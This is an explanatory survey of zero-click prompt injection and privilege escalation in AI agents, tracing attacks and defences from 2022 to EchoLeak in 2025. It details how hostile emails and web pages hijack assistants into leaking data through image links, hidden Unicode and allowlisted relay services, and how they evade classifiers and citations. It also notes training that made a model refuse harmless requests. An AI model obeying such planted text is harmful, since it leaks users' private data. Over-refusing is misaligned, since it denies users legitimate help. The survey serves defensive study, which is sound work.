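# Zero-click prompt injection and privilege escalation in AI agents

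## Agents, hidden instructions, clicks and privileges

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. If the software is a chatbot that only answers questions, the worst result is usually a bad answer. An AI agent is a language model that can call tools (to send email, open files, browse the web or run code) and choose its next step from what the tools return, so an attack on one can do much more damage. Agents work with their users' accounts, so an attacker who steers one can do some of what its user can do.

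An office worker, Maria, might connect an assistant to her mailbox and her company's file store. The assistant can search and read both, and it can send messages in her name. Anyone who knows Maria's email address can get text to the assistant by emailing her.

### One cycle of the agent

Ordinary software called the harness assembles what the model reads, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the resulting cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A mail assistant works in broadly the same way.

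Suppose Maria asks whether anything urgent came in this morning. The harness builds the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. Here the context contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and Maria's question. Each item has a role. OpenAI's roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Software then converts the context into tokens, which are integers that each represent a fragment of text, and the model generates more tokens one at a time. These form either a reply to Maria or a request for a tool call, such as a search for unread mail.

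The harness, not the model, runs the search. It appends the text of the messages to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, and Bolin notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of calls. The harness also carries the conversation history into later turns, so a hostile email that the assistant read at nine o'clock may still be in the context at ten, when Maria has moved on to something else.

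### Why instructions and data mix

Roles are a weaker barrier between Maria's question and a stranger's email than they seem. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the programming interface holds messages as separate typed records, but the model receives them as one sequence. Special tokens within that same sequence mark where a system or user message begins.

Databases once had a problem that looks very similar. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command written in SQL, the standard query language, a visitor who types SQL where the program expects a name can get that SQL executed. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the value separately. The command's structure is fixed before the blank is filled, so the database treats the input as a value even if it is valid SQL.

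David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection has no cure like the one for SQL injection, and that developers may never be able to eliminate it. Inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", so every attempt to separate data from instructions imposes a distinction that the technology itself lacks.

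Bhattarai and Vu (2026) state this as a theorem in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. If trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in a single token stream, and only the content and the model's own computation decide which is which, then some attacker's text will have a nonzero probability of passing for a trusted instruction. They only sketch the proof, arguing that text that looks right can satisfy a rule that judges text by how it looks. The theorem rules out a guarantee that such attacks will fail, but it doesn't establish how often they work. In tests by He and colleagues, forged role markers achieved three of 13 attack goals on one coding agent and none on the other five. This suggests that crude imitation of a user's message mostly fails against current models, though subtler text may succeed.

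### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the hostile text into the system. For example, a customer might try to make a shop's chatbot reveal its confidential configuration. These attacks usually harm the developer.

Indirect prompt injection places instructions in material that the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a file. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in their CV telling the system to approve the application. The candidate can do this without access to the system. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it leads an agent to take harmful actions.

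*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario close to Maria's situation. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One of the results is a fake marketing message with instructions to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the agent does both and presents an ordinary-looking summary. A log of tool calls would reveal the change, but such logs are long and users tend to look only at the final reply. The user has done nothing careless and has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

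### Grades of zero-click

A zero-click attack needs no click, approval or other mistake by the victim once the attacker's text has arrived. This definition covers quite different attacks, which can be grouped by what Maria has to do.

*The victim must click.* A hostile email makes the assistant show Maria a link whose address contains private data. The data is sent only if she clicks the link, so this is not a zero-click attack. An attack that works only if she approves an outgoing message is not zero-click either.

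Maria never opens the hostile email in her inbox. Days later she asks the assistant an ordinary question about a supplier, the search returns that email along with genuine ones, and the assistant acts on it. The attack counts as zero-click because Maria made no mistake, although it would not have happened without her question.

*The agent runs by itself.* It sorts the mailbox every morning at seven, or starts whenever a message arrives, without any human action. If it starts when a message arrives, the attacker also chooses when it runs and can try again by sending another email.

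The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the security industry's standard scale for rating software flaws, grades user interaction similarly. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* defines "active" interaction as requiring the victim to perform "specific, conscious interactions with the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload", or to subvert a protection. "Passive" covers limited, involuntary interaction, and "none" means that no human other than the attacker takes part. Following the attacker's link fits "active" best, asking the ordinary question is "passive", and only the unattended run is "none".

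Published scores do not always make these distinctions. Version 3.1 of the scale had only two values for user interaction, "none" and "required", and no "passive" value. Microsoft used that version to score EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in its Copilot assistant. The record reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists user interaction as "none", which does not show whether the user first had to ask the assistant something.

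An attack's grade also depends on approvals. If the harness requires Maria's approval before it sends anything, an attack that sends mail works only if she mistakenly approves it. Once she saves an allow rule, which lets later matching actions run without approval, the same attack can become zero-click.

### Privilege and the confused deputy

A privilege is a permission that a system has granted to someone or something. In computer security, the holder is called a principal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a standard 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes a principal as "the unit of accountability". The mail server in the example may recognize only one principal, Maria. The assistant sends its requests with her credentials, so the server cannot distinguish requests that began with her from those that began with a misunderstanding by the model or a stranger's email.

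The classic advice is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer formulated in 1974 as the rule that every program and every privileged user should work with no more privilege than the job requires (quoted in lecture slides by Seamons, 2017). An assistant that only summarises mail, for example, should not be able to send it. The advice is harder to follow when the job is open-ended. Maria wants an assistant that can answer a client and attach the right contract, but nobody knows in advance which file or recipient that will involve. David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Maria's assistant would then have no access to her files while reading a stranger's mail, because the stranger has no right to them. This would stop many attacks, but it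 would also stop the assistant from doing much of what Maria wants.

Least privilege limits how much authority a program holds, but a program can still use its legitimate authority for the wrong person. The standard example is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in that directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there.

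The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The faulty line of code is surprisingly hard to find. Hardy considers having the compiler reject certain file names, but objects that some users may legitimately write to that directory and that the list of sensitive files would need constant upkeep. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the licence. With the licence, the compiler "serves two masters". It has authority from both the user who runs it and the licence, but no way to indicate which it is using for a particular write. A deputy of this kind is confused about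 whose authority it is using, even though every component follows its rules.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and authorises access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. This works because a compiler's code can keep the two files apart. Maria's assistant also has two sources of direction, her request and the email, but the model reads both in one stream and its tool request may draw on either. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and says designers can reduce the risk but not remove it. That seems right for the model alone, but it does not follow that the software around it must be equally confusable, and much of the later work on defences depends on that difference.

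### What "privilege escalation" refers to

Privilege escalation occurs when a person, program or piece of text gains the use of authority it was not meant to have. Writers on agents use the term for at least three different events.

*Borrowed authority.* An outsider uses permissions that the agent already holds. The sender of a hostile email has no right to read Maria's files, but the assistant does, and the email makes it send one out. No settings change. This is Hardy's case with a language model in place of the compiler, and it is what Bhattarai and Vu mean by privilege escalation through prompt injection. They define the attacker's aim as an action or transfer of information that the deployment's policy would deny, so the definition depends heavily on how much the policy covers. If the policy lets the assistant send any file to any address, sending the wrong file to the wrong person does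 not violate it. Bhattarai and Vu accept that their proposed controls would not prevent harm through permitted actions.

*Promoted text.* Untrusted text gains the rank of a user or system instruction. He et al. call this "instruction privilege escalation". Content first reaches the agent as tool output, and the harness later labels it as a user message or system instruction when building a new context. This differs from forging a role marker because the harness itself applies the wrong label. Even a model that perfectly prioritizes instructions by rank will follow the text. The promotion does no harm by itself, but it removes a reason for the model to refuse.

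*New standing permissions.* The agent gains authority that it keeps after the task is over. Hostile text might lead Maria's assistant to save an allow rule for outgoing mail, or to give itself access to more folders. Deleting the hostile email would not undo the change. Hardy's licence is a precedent. A permission added for one purpose made previously safe code unsafe, though Tymshare's own engineers added it.

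A single attack can combine all of these, but their remedies differ. For example, removing the assistant's ability to send mail limits borrowed authority but does not stop a harness from mislabeling text.

### Attack success rates and their units

Tests of agents usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two rates can differ greatly. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded in 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The rate per attempt indicates how much work an attack took, while the rate per scenario indicates how often persistent attackers eventually succeeded.

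The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt, because participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all tries but 12.8% of submissions. Unlike an ordinary attacker, participants also saw the preceding conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

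Repeating an attack raises its chance of success because a model's output varies from one run to the next. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The number 392 comes from a published study that compared two methods of getting models to answer forbidden requests, counting the best of 392 responses for one and a single response for the other. The reported success rates, 89% and 31%, therefore could not show which method was better.

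The formula should not be applied to an average, though. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests of an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one try and 80% with 25. If every attack had the same independent 57% chance on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. The 80% rate suggests that some attacks nearly always worked and others hardly ever did.

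A description of any attack success rate should also include the attacker's effort and the method of judging. Against the same model, the strongest attack already in CAISI's test suite succeeded in 11% of cases, while the strongest attack testers developed for that model succeeded in 81%. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, scored by an automatic judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on each system, the measured failure rates average 60% and 46%.

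Finally, a success rate counts every success equally. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to sending out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The file theft succeeded much less often than average, but each success would have done far more damage.

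## 2022 to 2024: instructions hidden in web pages and email

In 2022 prompt injection was mostly a way to make a company's bot say embarrassing things. Developers were building products on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, by pasting a user's text after a fixed instruction, such as one to translate the text into French. On 11 September Riley Goodside posted examples in which the text for translation contained an order to ignore the instruction and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

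A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May. Willison hoped the fix would also resemble the one for SQL injection, with a model that takes instructions and data as separate inputs. One OpenAI model already did this, but instructions injected into the data input still worked. Within days, Willison (2022) acknowledged in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew of no reliable defence.

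That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Users soon got it to repeat its own instructions and announce the overthrow of the president.

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) named two attacks people were using on such bots. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model print text the attacker has chosen. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes the model print the developer's confidential instructions. Perez and Ribeiro tried both on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. Against text-davinci-002, the most capable GPT-3 version in the test, goal hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time and prompt leaking 23.6%. Against the least capable version, goal hijacking succeeded 13.8% of the time. They took this as a sign that better models were more vulnerable, which makes sense if following an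 attacker's instruction takes the same skill as following the developer's.

### Hidden text aimed at somebody else

In all these cases the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks that don't require this. Companies had begun connecting chatbots to search engines and mailboxes, which made possible what the paper named indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in something the victim's chatbot is likely to retrieve, then waits for it to do so.

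Attackers could place the instructions on a web page that ranks well in search results, in a comment inside a public code package, or in an email to someone whose assistant reads the mail. They could also set up a page to add the instructions to text that a visitor copies and later pastes into a chatbot. The instructions could be hidden from visitors in comments in the page's source code, which browsers do not display. Any visible text could be as short as a single line directing the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere.

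Greshake and colleagues tested three systems. The first was a chat application they built on OpenAI models, with mock tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, reading an address book and keeping notes. The second was Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. They put the hidden instructions in local files so that no other user could find them. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

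In the mail test, which is the closest to Maria's assistant, an incoming email made the application look up the user's contacts and send them the same text. Their own assistants might then read it and pass it on, so an email written in plain English could spread like a computer worm. In another test, the application saved the hostile instructions in its notes. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation. It then read the notes and came under the attacker's control again. A third attack made the model fetch new instructions from the attacker's server before answering.

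In the Bing Chat tests, the researchers played the user. Hidden text instructed the chatbot to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. It asked about plans for the next day, learned that the user was a journalist, asked whether the journalist wrote under a pen name, and offered a link with the name encoded in it. The instructions specified none of these tactics. Other hidden texts made Bing Chat give false summaries, leave *The New York Times* out of its answers, and promote a fake gift card that led to a request for the user's password. Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it accepted the same prompts from a web page.

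The attack on Copilot was much weaker. It worked in small examples but lost most of its effect inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates for any of the attacks because they considered long, changing conversations too hard to score. They did note that their first drafts often worked. They also had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins. They showed that a stranger could steer a live product through a web page, but did not establish how reliably.

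### How an image address carries data out

To steal data, an attacker who has steered a model still needs a way to get the data out. Bing Chat had no tool for sending email, but in 2023 researchers found that data could be sent out through the window that displayed the chat.

Chatbots usually write in Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary characters to mark headings, links and images. An image in Markdown is a web address with some punctuation around it. The client, meaning the web page or app that displays the conversation, turns it into a picture. The theft then takes four steps:

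1. The hostile text enters the context together with private material, such as the user's conversation or the rest of an open page.
2. Following the hostile text, the model adds an image to its answer. The address points to the attacker's server and ends with the private material, in the place where web addresses often carry search terms.
3. The client finds an image in the answer and requests it from the attacker's server, as browsers do automatically for images on a page.
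4. The request contains the whole address, so the private material is now in the server's log. It makes no difference whether the server sends back a picture.

The model calls no tool here, so a harness that checks only tool calls has nothing to block.

Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on the security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, demonstrated this on a live product. A user opened a web page and began chatting with Bing Chat about it. Hostile text on the page, which could have been a reader's comment or an advertisement, took effect at once, but the image appeared only two turns later. Its address contained an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, and a secret from further down the page. The user clicked on nothing the attacker supplied, so by the definition used here this was a zero-click attack, two years before EchoLeak, although it could reach only what was on the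 page and in the chat.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it. The part of the fix visible from outside was a content security policy, which now let the browser load images from only a few domains, including several of Bing's own. The model was presumably as easy to steer as before, but the browser would no longer load images from an attacker's server.

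Other products could also leak data through images. Willison (2023) described Roman Samoilenko's version of the attack on ChatGPT, which used an image one pixel wide and required the user to paste in text copied from a hostile page. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* reported that OpenAI at first declined to fix the problem and that Anthropic fixed the same flaw in Claude. In December 2023 OpenAI began checking image addresses before the client loaded them. Willison (2023) found this odd because blocking images from outside servers would have been the more obvious fix. When the flaw turned up in GitHub Copilot Chat in June 2024, Willison (2024) listed Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM as earlier cases.

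### Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Two findings published in August 2024 used links instead of images, and in both the user still had to click.

Slack AI, part of the workplace messaging service Slack, answers questions from the messages a user is allowed to see. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on a user who keeps an API key (a password for software) in a private channel. The attacker belongs to the same workspace but cannot read that channel, and posts instructions in a public channel with no other members. When the user asks Slack AI for the key, its search returns both messages. Slack AI then shows a false error message with a link for logging in again, and the link's address contains the key. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker, as Willison (2024) also explained.

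The answer cited only the user's own private channel, so the user had little chance of tracing the false message to its source. Slack initially told PromptArmor that the evidence was insufficient and that searching public channels was intended behaviour. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, Slack announced a patch one day after PromptArmor disclosed the issue publicly.

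The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's mail and documents, could start from outside the organisation. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* explains that instructions in a hostile email or shared document made Copilot search for more emails and files without asking for approval. Copilot then wrote what it found into a link, using special Unicode characters that computers process but screens do not display, a technique Rehberger called ASCII smuggling. The link looked harmless, but clicking it sent the hidden data to the attacker. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024) gave login codes as an example of what could leak. Rehberger had sent Microsoft the full attack chain in February, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* dates the public account to 26 August.

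### The first defences

Restricting images closes one exit. Researchers also tried to make the model less likely to obey strangers in the first place.

The simplest defenses change only what the harness puts into the context. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at Microsoft that marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey any instructions in it. The weakest version, delimiting, puts symbols before and after the document, so an attacker who learns the symbols can fake the end of the document. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding rewrites the document in a scheme such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and relies on the model to decode it.

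Hines and colleagues tested these defences on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation of one simple attack, an instruction to forget the task and reply with a particular keyword. Without a defence, the attack worked on more than half of the documents when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them. A warning alone barely helped. Delimiters cut the success rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models, such as GPT-4.

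They attributed the effect to a continuous signal of provenance, which shows the model at every word where the text came from. Google's later experiments, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), suggested instead that marks inserted every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that set off the unwanted behaviour. If so, an attacker might get round the marks with different phrasing.

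Sandwiching is simpler. The harness repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so Maria's question about urgent mail appears both before and after the emails. Developers hope the model will give the most weight to the last instruction it reads. However, the stranger's text is still in the context, and nothing prevents the model from following the stranger's instructions as well as Maria's.

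Other methods retrain the model, which costs more. Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025) describe experiments from 2022 in which attacks on GPT-3 models succeeded 31% of the time. Training on examples of attacks reduced this to nearly zero for the smaller models. In the most influential version of this approach, *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by role, with tool results at the bottom.

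The model should not ignore every lower-ranked instruction, since a customer may reasonably ask a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer the whole request. For conflicting ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. To cover web pages, they trained another model to write injections that fooled the first, inserted the injections into search results, and kept the original answer as the correct one.

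The researchers trained the model to ignore every instruction in text from web pages and tools. This is safe but inconvenient for someone like Maria, who may want her assistant to follow the steps in a colleague's email. The training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. It also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks. The training doesn't help when the harness mislabels text, the problem that He and colleagues later described.

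*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) came closest to the separate inputs that Willison had wanted. An application supplies its instruction and its data separately. Software called the front end joins them with reserved tokens and deletes any imitation of those tokens from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one imitation can join the surrounding characters into another. An outsider therefore cannot forge the boundary between instruction and data. Chen and colleagues then trained the model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples whose data contained a second instruction, which the correct response ignored.

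The StruQ paper tested its defence on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, using 208 inputs with the hostile text at the end of the data, the position most favourable to the attacker. The strongest handwritten attack inserted a fake answer to the original task, as if it were finished, and then a new instruction. It succeeded on 96% of inputs without the defence and on none with it. No handwritten attack succeeded on more than 2% of inputs against StruQ, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

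Automatically optimised attacks did far better. One method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the model's internal calculations to adjust a string of characters over hundreds of rounds until the model complies. It still succeeded on 58% of inputs with Llama and 56% with Mistral, though an outside attacker often lacks the access it requires. The result shows a limit to the comparison with SQL, because StruQ's front end can guarantee that nobody forges the boundary, but training the model to respect that boundary provides no such guarantee.

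Detectors work without changes to the agent's model. A separate classifier or language model inspects incoming text, or the agent's output, and raises an alarm if it finds an injection. Willison doubted this approach as early as September 2022, when he reproduced an example by Marco Buono in which the hostile text included an instruction to report nothing wrong, and the detector followed it. Greshake and colleagues argued that a simple detector may miss encoded instructions, while one capable of decoding them may also follow them. In April 2023, Willison proposed giving the tools to a model that never reads untrusted text, an idea that later designs adopted.

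### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

A test that counts printed keywords says little about an agent that can move money. Two benchmarks from 2024 measured tool calls instead.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Each request leads the agent to read text that outsiders can write. For example, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. Thirty of the attacker instructions cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a front door. The other 32 steal data, which requires the agent to fetch the data and then email it to the attacker.

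Each test case begins as if the agent had already made the right first tool call, gives it the doctored result and checks what it does next. The main metric is the share of replies in which the attack succeeds, excluding those too garbled to judge. The attack succeeded 24% of the time against a GPT-4 agent given written instructions on how to call tools. When the hostile text began with a stock phrase about disregarding earlier instructions, the rate rose to 47%. The same phrase lowered the rate for Claude 2 from 11% to 3%, perhaps because that model had learned to resist text containing it. Against a version of GPT-4 trained specifically to call tools, the attack succeeded about 7% of the time with or without the phrase. In the data-theft cases, once the first GPT-4 agent had fetched the private data, it almost always sent the data to the attacker.

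*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on complete tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank. It has 74 tools and 97 user tasks, some needing up to 18 tool calls. Each task is paired with the attacker goals for its environment, and the 27 goals produce 629 security cases in total. The hostile text appears where a stranger could realistically have put it, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts, for instance to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

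AgentDojo has three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which it carries out the attacker's task. The first two are needed to interpret the third, because an agent can have a low attack success rate just by refusing everything or by being too weak to carry out the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, as Perez and Ribeiro had found with GPT-3.

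The standard attack was a message saying that the agent must do the attacker's task before the user's. It is not obvious how sandwiching would stop this, since the repeated user request does not contradict the message. Even so, attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and adding a detector cut the rate to 8%. Attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was conspicuously sensitive, such as emailing a security code. Even without an attack, every agent completed less than 66% of the user tasks.

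Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at particular defences, and it stayed in use longer than the models of 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives its size as more than 900 combinations of tasks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers.

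### Expectations in late 2024

By late 2024 the problem looked serious but manageable. OpenAI had built the instruction hierarchy into GPT-4o mini, and several published defences had cut the success rates of fixed sets of attacks to a few per cent. No large theft through prompt injection was publicly known. Hines and colleagues had written in March that real cases were "relatively minor and limited to the research community", and the Slack and Copilot findings that summer also came from researchers.

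Researchers building defences were more cautious than their best results might suggest. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks, and Debenedetti and colleagues thought that stopping attackers who adapt would probably require significant breakthroughs in separating instructions from data. Their caution proved justified in October 2025, when researchers broke most of the published defences they tried by tailoring their attacks to each one.

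## 2025: EchoLeak and the theft of data without a click

The Bing Chat leak of 2023 could reach only an open page and the chat about it, and the Copilot attack of 2024 needed a click. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that had neither limit. An outsider sent an employee one email. Later, while the employee read Copilot's answer to an ordinary question, private data went to the attacker's server. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

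Ravia (2025) gives Aim Labs' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Reddy and Gujral (2025), two researchers at George Washington University, later wrote a case study, *EchoLeak*. They worked from public material and did not repeat the attack, so their paper adds analysis and proposed defences but no independent test.

### From an email to an answer

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, it searches their mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats for related passages and adds them to the model's context. Only employees can query Copilot, but an outsider could carry out the attack by emailing an employee from any address.

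The email had no effect until the system retrieved it into the context to answer a question. Many retrieval systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then pick the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. A short email has a single embedding, so it matches few questions.

Aim Labs considered repeating the instructions with garbled spelling. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, garbling a text moved its embedding far from the original's, although the researchers expected a language model to interpret both versions correctly. They did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they chose a simpler method. They wrote a long email in sections, headed each one as a guide to a staff matter such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions in each. If retrieval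 splits long messages into pieces, each section gives the email another chance to match a question. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying" and reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no retrieval rate.

The instructions directed the model to choose the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address. This information could come from the conversation so far, any file or message that Copilot had retrieved, or details loaded in advance, such as the organisation's name. Reddy and Gujral write in one passage that the email could make Copilot access internal files, but Ravia claims only that the attack could leak what was already in the context, which is less than everything the employee had permission to read.

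### Four safeguards

Microsoft ran a classifier to stop injections before they reached the model, but it could work only if hostile instructions looked different from ordinary business mail. Aim Labs got an email past it by writing the instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Hostile instructions don't have to look different, because a model can follow a request addressed to somebody else. Office mail is also full of requests to find and compile things, so a classifier strict enough to catch this email might block a lot of legitimate mail. Ravia adds that developers need good collections of real injections to train classifiers, and that these are scarce.

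The next safeguard was a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answer before the user could click them. It recognised the usual Markdown notation, in which the address directly follows the link's text. But Markdown also lets a writer put the address elsewhere and refer to it by a label, like a footnote. The filter missed that form, so the user's screen still showed a working link, which gave Aim Labs an attack that needed one click. This was an ordinary programming error: the filter and the display software followed different rules for reading the same text.

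Replacing the link with an image removed the need for a click, because browsers request images automatically. The filter missed images with labelled addresses too. However, Microsoft had also set a content security policy, the kind of allowlist that had ended the Bing Chat leak. It allowed a few dozen domains, most of them Microsoft's, so the browser blocked images from the attacker's server. Such a policy controls where the browser sends a request but not what the server does with it, so it protects private data only if no server on the list forwards requests elsewhere.

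Aim Labs found two Microsoft services that would fetch material from an address contained in a request. The first, a SharePoint function, worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The second, a Teams service that Reddy and Gujral describe as a preview tool, needed no invitation. The image address in Copilot's answer therefore pointed to a permitted Teams domain and contained the attacker's address and the stolen data. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker. The Teams service was designed on the assumption that a request from a user's browser reflected what the user wanted. This makes it a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, although it involves no language model.

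Ravia's list of defeated safeguards also includes Copilot's source citations. The email told its supposed reader not to mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the citations. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

### Repair, score and known harm

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repair work to April and the complete fix to May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs released the details. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft had made the repair on its own servers and that customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs knew of no setting that administrators could have used to prevent the attack before the repair.

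Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The official record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also lists a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organisations judged that the attack was easy, required no privileges or user interaction, and caused a serious loss of confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of integrity (unauthorised changes to data). Neither score measures how often the attack worked, and Aim Labs published no success rate.

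Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and on 14 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation. Since Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, outsiders must rely largely on Microsoft's word. When Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, they can only mean that researchers demonstrated it on a real product.

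### Was it zero-click, and was it the first?

EchoLeak is a zero-click attack by the definition used here, because the victim did not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) overstated this by saying that the attack worked "without any user interaction", since the victim had to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. That condition hardly reduces the risk for a company whose staff use Copilot every day, but it does mean that the attacker could not choose when the attack ran or what else was in Copilot's context.

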